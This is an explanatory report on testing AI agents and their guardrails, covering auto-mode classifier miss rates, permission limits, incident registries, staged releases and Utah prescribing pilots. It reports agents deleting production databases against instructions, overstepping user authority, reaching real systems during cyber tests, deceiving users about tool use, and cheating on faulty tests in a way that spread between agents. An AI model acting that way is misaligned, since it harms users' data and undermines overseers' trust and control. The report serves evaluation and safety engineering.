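Claude Code's auto mode has some of the most detailed published measurements of any guardrail. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. Anthropic published tests of it in March and August 2026. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) report independent tests.

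| Test | Bad cases | Missed | Good cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues | bad actions among 253, after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | 32% of the good actions it checked |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs harmful code | 63% ended in harm | 4% of 102 harmless versions |

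The miss rates differ mainly because the tests contain different bad actions. Ji and colleagues attribute their 81% to a different workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. In their test, 36.8% of the actions were of a type that the classifier is designed not to check, but it also missed 70% of the bad actions that it did check. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so their result may not hold for the product Anthropic ships.

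Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from the test closest to ordinary work, but with only 52 actions the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out bad actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

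The March test also showed that reducing a guardrail's false alarms can make it miss more bad actions. A fast filter missed 6.6% of the bad actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of everything the filter flagged cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 were bad, about 1% of the actions blocked by the filter alone would be bad, compared with 17% of those blocked after the second check.

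Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those in which users approved actions themselves. This is decent evidence that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, although people may choose different modes for different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they don't give a residual failure rate.

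Wu and colleagues also compared several approval systems on 682 coding tasks. Without an approval system, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Five systems that judge an action by its text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%. The text of a command often doesn't show what the code it runs will do. Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because 275 of the tasks contained malicious instructions that someone had planted.

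In the tasks with harmful code, the model that approves Caper's commands let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it saw only the conversation. When it also saw what the command had done, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Giving a checker information that the agent didn't have may therefore prevent shared failures better than choosing a checker from another vendor.

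Rollback did worse when the agent had to decide what to undo. One system showed the agent its changes after each command, but the agent reversed changes in only 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 35.3% of the 102 ended in harm. On the larger set of tasks, this system did no better than having no approval at all. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that nobody can recall a password once it has been sent.

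### Rule-based checks in customer service

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a guardrail very similar to one the refund desk might use, on airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Before every change to the database, a program checked the agent's request against written rules and the current booking. In 100 conversations, it blocked 33 requests, including 14 cancellations of ineligible bookings and 8 wrong compensation amounts. The agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points, presumably because the agent could correct itself after a request was blocked, and the rate of wrongful outcomes fell by 19 points.

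The program let through no changes that broke a rule, and it blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the benchmark's own solutions. With 49 cases, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.9%. The check for violations used the same rules that the program enforced, so the result shows that the program worked but not that the rules covered every possible error.

Rules like these are fast. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a typical check took under a millisecond, while Caper's model took about three seconds. But the rules can use only what is in the records. A rule can check that an order is refundable, but only a guardrail that reads the conversation can check that the customer agreed to store credit.

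A control that only blocks actions also can't make an agent take an action it has omitted. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that missing tool calls made up 52% to 57% of failures in the stronger models it tested. Its guardrail outperformed instructions added to the agent's prompt, but it corrected only 19.9% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

### Replacing a claim about behaviour with one about permissions

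To claim that the refund agent will never request the wrong customer's record is to predict how a language model will handle inputs nobody has listed. No number of error-free runs can prove that claim, and the count would start again from zero with a new model version.

The owner can instead claim that the database returns only the records of the customer logged in to the conversation. A tester can log in as one customer and request thousands of other customers' records without running the agent, and every attempt should fail. The rule is short enough for engineers to inspect or even prove correct. This evidence still holds when the model changes, because the permission doesn't depend on the model. The owner has to repeat the test only when someone changes the database, the login system or the agent's access rights.

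A limit on an agent's data access works only if it covers every route to the data. If the agent can also search old support emails, a database permission won't stop it from finding another customer's address there. So the owner has to list every tool and data source the agent can use, which is a much shorter list than everything customers might ask. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority "as if it were an untrusted service account" and enforcing the limits through a mechanism that the agent can't disable or alter.

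Limits can also cap the damage from failures they don't prevent. If the payment system stops the agent after $15,000 of refunds in a day, the company can't lose more than that daily through wrong refunds. But the limits don't stop the agent from refunding $60 instead of $40, so the owner still has to test how often it gets amounts wrong.

Limits reduce what the agent can do, and some need upkeep. Suppose 3% of refund requests come from people who received an order as a gift and need help with the buyer's record. The database permission would send all 300 of these a month to a clerk, adding 15 hours of work at three minutes each. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

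Detectors can also make an agent less useful. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that guardrails eliminated abnormal behaviour in 41 of 100 coding tasks and introduced it in 3, but the completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 49% to 42%. In Wu and colleagues' larger comparison, the agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without approval and 44.0% to 53.1% with the systems that judge text. An owner who measures only prevented harm would miss this loss of usefulness and would give a perfect score to a guardrail that blocked everything.

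### Testing the combined system

An agent's failure rate and a guardrail's miss rate, measured separately, may not predict how the agent and guardrail perform together. The harness alone can make a large difference to how an agent behaves. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded when they did something the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in a harness that pauses to ask the user before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in more permissive ones.

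The test's wording can matter just as much. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. The test shouldn't list the agent's limits in every request if real customers and staff don't.

Testing the agent and the guardrail separately may not save many runs. Like the clerk, a guardrail has to stop 29 out of 29 severe actions to support a miss rate of at most 10%. Unless the owner plants severe actions in the test, an agent that attempts one in every 1,000 requests would need about 29,000 requests to produce 29 of them. Testing the combined system directly would take almost the same number.

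The test also has to include both requests that the system should refuse and requests that it should carry out. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses 24 airline tasks in which the agent has to refuse and 26 in which it has to change a booking. These tasks are enough to expose a guardrail that blocks too much or too little, but too few to establish a low miss rate. Even if a guardrail stopped a violation in all 24 refusal tasks, it could still miss up to 12% of them in general.

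For the refund desk, the owner should run the full system in a sealed copy of the live environment, with the same model, instructions, rules and access rights. The owner should then count how many exposures the agent attempts, how many are blocked and how many would have reached a customer. Access rights need particular care because if the agent's test account can see only one customer's records but its live account can see them all, 30,000 clean test runs are no evidence that the live permissions will prevent exposures.

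## What documented failures and the spread of guardrails show

Someone has to think of a failure before anyone can write a test or a rule for it, and records of past failures are the best source of ideas. Because lists of agent failures keep getting longer and companies keep adding guardrails, some people also infer that builders don't trust their own tests.

### Classifying failures

Engineers in older fields use failure mode and effects analysis, which lists each way a system can fail along with its causes, its warning signs and the controls against it. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI and sort failures into four levels. On the refund desk, the levels might look like this:

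| Level | Example | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | the agent misreads an order's price | wrong results on orders with known prices | a rule that compares the refund with the order |
| Operational loop | the agent repeats a payment that has already gone through | identical tool calls in a row | a limit on retries |
| Agent's conduct | the agent opens another customer's record | a request for a record from outside the conversation | a database permission |
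| Network and governance | one agent's summary leaves out a fact that the next agent needs | details disappear between agents | the next agent reads the original messages |

A failure belongs to the operational loop if the agent skipped a check or didn't stop when it should have. It is also a failure of conduct if the agent then did something it had no authority to do. One incident can therefore count at several levels, so the totals for each level may add up to more than the number of incidents.

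The analysis tabulates the causes, warning signs and controls for 12 failure modes. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action. An attempted destructive command is a warning sign, and the controls include narrower permissions and a separate check before the action. An owner who fills in such a table before releasing an agent can see which known failures have no control.

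Other researchers start from failures they have observed. Lu and colleagues examined why agents failed AlphaEval's tasks and found six modes that they consider invisible to coding benchmarks:

- An early error spreads. A wrong start date for a clinical trial makes the dates of all later visits wrong.
- The agent can't make a subjective judgement, such as whether a job applicant has a passion for technology.
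- The agent retrieves outdated or false information.
- Parts of a long document contradict each other. One report put a market at $50 billion and, two pages later, at $80 billion.
- The agent meets the stated goal but breaks an unstated constraint.
- The content is reasonable, but its format is useless to the next person or program.

These failures come from benchmark runs, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in the companies' daily work. When conflicting constraints left a procurement problem with no solution, most responses gave a made-up "best effort" answer instead of indicating that none existed. This is easy to test for, and the refund agent's test suite should include requests that the policy makes impossible to fulfil.

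*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. It defines 14 failure modes based on 150 run records, and a larger collection contains more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks labeled with these modes. The modes fall into three groups: flaws in system design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as conflicting objectives; and inadequate checking of the result. Annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

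Later work found limits to how much such a classification can help an individual team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a team can't tell from its system's design which of the 14 modes to expect. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in characteristically different ways, and that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Model judges also disagreed about the causes of failures, even with the same inputs and definitions. A team therefore has to collect and examine its own failures, and a published list can only suggest what to look for.

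### Incidents and the tests before them

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 published events, records that the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each one. A code freeze that exists only as an instruction fails if the agent disobeys it. The alternative is a permission that blocks changes, which an engineer could have tested by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a table in a copy of the database.

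It is unclear what Replit had tested beforehand, which is typical. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on how any control performed, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a test missed the failure, someone ignored its result, or nobody ran a test.

Similar accidents followed. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment in July, and that backups restored only part of the lost data. An ordinary benchmark can easily miss this kind of mistake, because an agent in a sandbox with no production database can't confuse production with a test environment, however many runs it completes.

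The best-documented case of tests missing a failure involves Claude Code, whose users complained in spring 2026 that its quality had dropped. One cause was a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. According to Anthropic, the change that introduced the bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle and then resumed, and an unrelated experiment hid it from most staff even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

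InfoQ (2026) describes two further problems that Anthropic's checks missed at the time. One was a change to the agent's instructions that lowered quality by 3%, which the test suite was too narrow to detect. Detecting a drop that small can take well over a thousand runs of each version. The other was a bug involving idle sessions, which more runs of the same tests would never have revealed because none of them included the condition that triggered it. Anthropic plans to address both gaps by running broader test suites for each change to the instructions and having more staff use exactly the version that customers get.

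Sometimes the test environment fails. In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached real outside systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

### Failures that spread between agents

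Each of these accidents involved an agent working for a user or a tester. Many companies now run agents in teams, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that interactions between agents can make known failures more common and create new ones.

Vaid (2026) demonstrates a large effect of this kind in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, usually by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

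In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups ran on the same model and were under the same rule against cheating. A company that tested the model only working alone would have underestimated its rate of cheating in such a team by a factor of 13.

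Rejecting the cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. A reviewing model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents learn a working method from the record as well as treating it as permission. This is a problem for guardrails too, since other agents may learn from a blocked action if they can read about it. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but after that 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

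Some of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. So a test of a single agent can also give a misleading result if the test instructions differ by one sentence from those used in deployment.

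The 94% figure won't hold everywhere. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

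Still, the experiments show that the operating conditions in a reliability claim have to include what an agent can see of other agents' work. Suppose several refund agents share a file of notes on past decisions. One of them grants a refund outside the return period, the payment goes through, and the agent records the decision as "approved". Other agents may then copy that decision. The owner could run 30,000 test conversations without seeing this if each began with an empty file. The failures would also come in clusters, so the zero-failure bound, which assumes independent runs, would not apply. The owner can test for the problem by putting a few bad precedents in the file.

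### Causes without rates

Incident lists are useful for finding gaps in a test suite. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 92 records describe failures that nobody provoked, and 87 of those caused real harm. They compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark of 1,054 cases, and found that every benchmark case involves an attacker. An agent could therefore pass all of them and still delete the wrong database during normal use.

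The lists can't show how often agents fail, because they don't record how much work the agents did. An agent that deleted five databases in 100,000 tasks would be safer than one that deleted a single database in 1,000 tasks. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify the causes of failures.

Percentages within a list are misleading too. Harm occurred in 54% of the registry's records about fully autonomous generative agents, but in only 8% of those about agents that need approval for consequential actions. This is weaker evidence for approval than it looks, because 23 of the 25 records about agents that need approval are researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, which rarely involve harm. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents are reports of real events. Across the whole catalogue, after adjusting for how events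 became public, the share of records with harm is 41% for agents that need approval and 45% for fully autonomous ones, though these figures depend on a few records.

Successful controls also seldom appear in public sources, as Kumar and colleagues note, so a registry can't show which controls work best. If a permission stops an agent from deleting a database, for example, there is usually nothing to report.

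The cybersecurity tests are a rare case in which both the number of incidents and the total number of runs are known. In Anthropic's review, quoted by Willison (2026), six of 141,006 runs reached real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so the six runs are closer to three independent incidents. The rate applies only to tests in which models were instructed to break into a system, and can't be used to estimate how often an agent handling refunds would fail. The count also depended on a search of the logs, which Anthropic carried out after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest incident had happened in April, about three months before Anthropic made it public.

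### The chance of a new kind of failure

An owner who keeps a log of failures can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet in the log. The owner sorts the failures by kind, counts the kinds that have occurred exactly once, and divides by the total number of failures. If 12 of 60 recorded failures are of a kind seen only once, that chance is about 12/60, or 20%.

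To see why, imagine shuffling the 60 failures and looking at the last one. It is new only if none of the other 59 is of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 60. The next real failure should behave in roughly the same way, as long as these assumptions hold:

- The next failure comes from the same mix as the earlier ones and doesn't depend on them. A new model, tool or guardrail changes the mix.
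- Someone notices and records every kind of failure equally reliably. If wrong refunds lead to complaints but data exposures go unnoticed, the estimate covers mainly wrong refunds.
- The definition of a kind stays fixed. With only the four levels as categories, 60 failures would probably include no level seen just once, so the estimate would be zero. If the owner described every failure in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate would be 100%.

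A practical rule is to treat two failures as the same kind if one control would have stopped both. The estimate then gives the chance that the next failure needs a control the owner hasn't thought of.

The estimate is also imprecise, because it is based on only 60 failures. If another 8 kinds of failure have occurred exactly twice, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 37%.

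The 20% is a share of failures and doesn't measure how often they occur. If the 60 failures came from 10,000 requests, the chance that the next request produces a new kind of failure is about 12 in 10,000, which is 12 times the refund agent's limit on data exposures. If more than one in twelve of those new failures exposed a customer's data, the agent would exceed the limit through failures that are not in its log.

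Public incident lists are a poor basis for estimating how common new kinds of agent failure are. Journalists prefer new stories, so they are less likely to report the tenth deleted database than the first, which makes new kinds of failure look more common than they are. Failures that leave no visible damage may never appear on the lists.

### Whether guardrails show distrust of tests

One argument is that companies add guardrails because testing has not shown that their agents are safe enough. Guardrails block some harmless requests, need upkeep and can make an agent finish less of its work, so a company would be unlikely to accept them if its tests had already settled the question. The people who build agents know them best, and on this view their spending on guardrails is better evidence of what they believe than their statements about testing. The Claude Code bug also shows that a well-equipped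 company can run every usual kind of test and still miss a fault.

The opposing view is that documenting failures and adding guardrails is normal engineering. Aircraft have backup instruments and stall warnings, and nobody takes these as a sign that the manufacturer distrusts its flight tests. Engineers work out how a part can fail, design against it and record both. On this view, a long list of failure modes, each with a control, suggests care, and a very short list would be more worrying.

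Both sides can explain equally well why an agent that passes its tests has guardrails, so counting guardrails can't settle the dispute. The two sides do disagree about other things that outsiders can observe.

| Question | If builders distrust tests | If this is normal engineering | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the guardrails? | on nearly everything the agent does | mainly where harm is severe or permanent | Claude Code edits project files without a check because users can undo the edits |
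| Do builders test the guardrails? | rarely, since they distrust tests | routinely | Anthropic published miss and false-alarm rates |
| Do known failures recur? | often, since builders can't show that a fix works | rarely, once the cause is known | agents have repeatedly deleted production data |

The way developers place and test guardrails supports the normal-engineering view, at least among large developers. Anthropic measured how well people and an automated check detected dangerous commands, then replaced most permission prompts with the check. A company that distrusted tests in general would have no reason to act on such a measurement.

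The repeated deletions count against the comparison with aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which the agent had access to a production server. By then the cause and the remedy were well known. The missing step was to restrict the agent's access, so better tests of the model wouldn't have helped much. In aviation, a regulator can order every airline to fix a known fault, but a company that gives a coding agent its database password may never have heard of the Replit case. The comparison therefore fits what careful developers do better than it fits the many businesses that use their products. Without data on how many tasks agents perform, nobody can say whether such deletions are becoming rarer per task.

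Aviation also shows that the two views are compatible. Tests alone can't show that flight software meets its strictest requirements, so engineers rely on design for the most severe failures. Not trusting tests alone in these cases is normal engineering. The same is true of the refund desk on a smaller scale. A short test can show that the agent meets the limit on wrong amounts, so an owner who adds a guardrail because they doubt the result has lost faith in the test. For the limit on data exposures, a database permission is cheaper than the long test, so choosing it is little evidence of what the owner thinks of testing.

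### Reporting, usage and sales

Failure lists may be growing because more failures are being reported, which would have little to do with either view. If so, many entries would be findings by researchers, and counts would jump when someone started looking. The registry fits this description. Of its 487 records, 285 are demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only 5 of those involved harm to anyone. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative agents that acted on their own or a user's behalf, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Another company's disclosure also prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's three incidents.

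Some lists also cover much more than agents. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Lists of failure modes can also grow without new failures when researchers divide the same events differently. Pan and colleagues' 12 modes, Cemri and colleagues' 14 and AlphaEval's 6 overlap, so together they describe fewer than 32 distinct ways for an agent to fail.

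Greater usage would have the same effect. If companies gave agents ten times as much work while the failure rate fell by half, the number of incidents would grow fivefold. Someone who saw only the list would conclude that agents were getting less reliable. To separate changes in usage from changes in reliability, a list must include the number of tasks or hours behind each count, which companies have but rarely publish.

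Sales plausibly explain part of the growth. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, and Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian. Kumar and colleagues' employer also sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest their paper discloses. A seller benefits from a long list, so it has little reason to leave out doubtful cases. The length of a seller's list is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous agents are, even if all the events on it are real.

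Sales pitches are a weaker explanation for the use of guardrails. Many of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* limited their agents by fixing the workflow in advance or giving them read-only access, and teams can do either without a vendor. An agent's owner can look for the reasons behind each guardrail by noting the failure that prompted it and how many test runs would have made it unnecessary. A guardrail that no failure prompted may owe more to a sales pitch, although a sandbox can be worth having because nobody can list every failure it would contain.

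## Staged release and the comparison of predicted with observed failures

Public lists of failures leave out how much work the agents did, but a company that runs its own agent can count both the agent's failures and the requests it handled. Deployment can therefore supply evidence that testing didn't, as long as the company limits the damage. The usual method is a staged release, in which the agent gets more traffic or less supervision at each step if the results so far are good enough.

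### From a shadow run to full traffic

A release can start with a shadow run. The new agent receives copies of real requests, and the company records what it would do without acting on it. A clerk or the old version still serves the customer, so the run poses no risk to anyone. On the refund desk, the owner could compare a month of shadow decisions with what the clerks paid. As with a replayed log, the comparison fails if the agent asks the customer something the clerk didn't.

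After that, the agent can take a small share of live traffic. This limits the damage it can do, but evidence also accumulates more slowly. With 1% of the refund desk's traffic, the agent handles 100 requests a month. It would need about 18 days to complete the 59 clean requests that support the limit on wrong amounts, and 25 years to complete the 30,000 that support the limit on data exposures.

The owner can use the evidence so far to set the size of the next stage. After n requests without an exposure, the exposure rate could still be about 3/n. At that rate, a further n/3 requests would cause about one exposure on average. If the owner accepts that risk at each stage and starts with 3,000 clean test runs, the first live stage can have 1,000 requests and the second 1,333. After eight clean stages, the test runs and live requests total about 30,000.

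The owner should also decide in advance what result will stop the release. Suppose the owner wants to keep an agent that gets 2% of refund amounts wrong and withdraw one that gets 5% wrong, with a 5% chance of either mistake. In the standard sequential test, each wrong refund adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, to a running score, and each correct one subtracts ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.031. The agent moves to the next stage if the score falls to −2.94 and goes back to the developers if it reaches +2.94 (the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05). It can pass with 95 correct refunds in a row, and each wrong one raises the number of correct ones it needs by about 29. Four wrong refunds among the first 27 end the release. On average, the test takes about 220 requests for the 2% agent and 160 for the 5% agent.

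Ending the release means rolling back, that is, sending new requests to the old version or to the clerks. This is quick only if the old version still works with the current database and tools, so the rollback is worth rehearsing. Rolling back also doesn't undo refunds and messages that have already gone out.

### The Utah prescribing pilots

Utah runs some of the clearest public examples of staged release. Under temporary agreements, the state lets companies try AI systems that its laws would otherwise obstruct. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes without prior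 approval and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third, physicians review a sample once a week.

If the physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of wrong prescriptions below about 3%. If they still find nothing by the 500th patient, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 0.5% if the second stage's 500 patients are in addition to the first 100. So even if the first stage finds no errors, the system starts to prescribe alone when up to 3 in 100 of its prescriptions could be wrong, which would mean 12 wrong prescriptions over the next 400 patients.

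This risk seems acceptable for acne creams because the system can't prescribe oral medicines, doesn't treat severe acne and can only choose from preapproved treatments. In the second stage, a physician would also usually see a mistake within a day. The same schedule would be far too short for blood thinners.

The first stage is unlikely to finish without a failure if every disagreement between a clinician and the system counts as one. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. The pilot therefore needs a rule for which disagreements count as failures. The first stage can also test the company's figure as a prediction. If the true agreement rate were 96%, nine or more disagreements in 100 cases would happen only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence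 that the figure doesn't hold in Utah.

Another pilot, of Legion's system for renewing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. The system can pass the first stage with four disagreements, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. It can pass the second with nine, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.6%. A system that physicians disagree with 2% of the time should just miss the first mark, but it has a 44% chance of passing.

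The state's first such pilot suggests that marks this high may be hard to reach because physicians disagree with each other. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. If physicians disagree this often, whether a system reaches a pass mark of 98% or 99% depends partly on which physicians review its recommendations.

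The 97% agreement rate is also too high, because physicians sought a second opinion only after a disagreement, which could only raise the rate. A second physician might have objected to some of the cases that the first approved. In the 28% of cases where the system did not recommend renewal, physicians thought it was right 69% of the time and too cautious the rest. All of the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

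Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage. Accounts of the second stage differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians will review the next 1,000 patients' cases afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare says the company will sample 10% of cases. The difference matters because a record without failures covers only the cases someone checked. A thousand reviews without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but a 10% sample would include only 100 reviews, and the limit would again be 3%.

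The best feature of the Doctronic pilot is its reporting. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a monthly count of the requests that the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Disagreements can therefore be compared with the number of cases reviewed. After about three months, the office knew of no serious safety incidents but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

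### Drift, new versions and repairs

An agent's failure rate can change after release even if nobody modifies the agent, because customers, products and policies change. Suppose Nolla's weekly sample contained 20 prescriptions, and the share of all prescriptions that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 3%. The chance that a weekly sample included at least one wrong prescription would rise from about 10% to 46%. One week with an error is therefore weak evidence that the rate has risen, and the reviewers might need a month or two to be sure.

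Pan and colleagues, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend watching for earlier signs too, both in the requests, such as a new kind of question, and in the agent's behaviour, such as a rise in the share of cases it hands over or that people overrule. These signs are much more common than failures, so a change shows up sooner. They also cause more false alarms, since a new product can change the requests without making the agent any worse.

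Changing the agent is a bigger problem, because a new model may not fail on the same requests as the old one. OpenAI researchers tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving the user about tool use. When GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, the measured rates of 11 of the 20 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Some of that change is probably noise, and the researchers found rates also vary a lot during a single model's deployment. But an owner who assumed the old model's rates still held would often have been wrong.

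A change to a tool can have the same effect. If the order database starts returning dates with the day before the month, an unchanged agent might read 3 November as 11 March and refuse a refund that is well within the return period. The earlier test runs provide no evidence about this error because none of them contained dates in that format. The test of the database permission is still valid because it doesn't depend on how the agent reads dates.

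New versions also arrive quickly. The OpenAI data covers four models in roughly eight months, or about two months per model. Verifying the refund desk's limit on data exposures takes three months of traffic, so an owner who always switched to the newest model would never finish verifying any version.

Engineers in older fields have a similar problem whenever they repair a machine, and they use reliability-growth models to deal with it. Such a model treats failures as a stream that thins out as repairs remove their causes. Pan and colleagues would apply these models to AI by counting retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission as a repair. In one common form, the total number of failures after t requests is

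N(t) = a · t^b

The failure rate is constant if b is 1 and falling if b is less than 1. The current rate is the slope of the curve, b · N(t)/t.

Suppose the refund desk has 60 failures of all kinds in its first 10,000 requests and another 30 in the next 10,000, while the team repairs what it finds. Total failures grow from 60 to 90 as the number of requests doubles, so b is ln(1.5)/ln(2), or about 0.585. The current failure rate is then 0.585 × 90/20,000, or 0.26%, so the average of 0.45% over the whole period overstates how often the repaired agent fails.

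The model is much less useful for reaching very low failure rates. If the same trend continued, the overall failure rate would fall to 1 in 10,000 only after about 53 million requests, or 440 years at the desk's current volume. The curve also assumes that future repairs will work as well as past ones. Switching to a new AI model breaks that assumption because it can remove a hundred old failures and introduce several new ones at once, so the owner should then start a new curve. For systems that retrain themselves, Pan and colleagues would treat each update as a repair with its own version number, test it independently, and compare the failure rates before and after.

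### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the fullest precedent for learning about an AI system's reliability from its use. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

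Companies have since put cars on the road without first meeting that standard, and evidence on milder harms has arrived much sooner. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in that result, but a difference this large would be hard to produce by choosing a favorable comparison. The distance is still too short to settle the question about deaths. Even with no deaths in 56.7 million miles, we could conclude only that the rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate.

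Trends are harder to establish than they look. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the California records of test cars leaving autonomous mode, which contain 479 such disengagements from four companies. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in a month as

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

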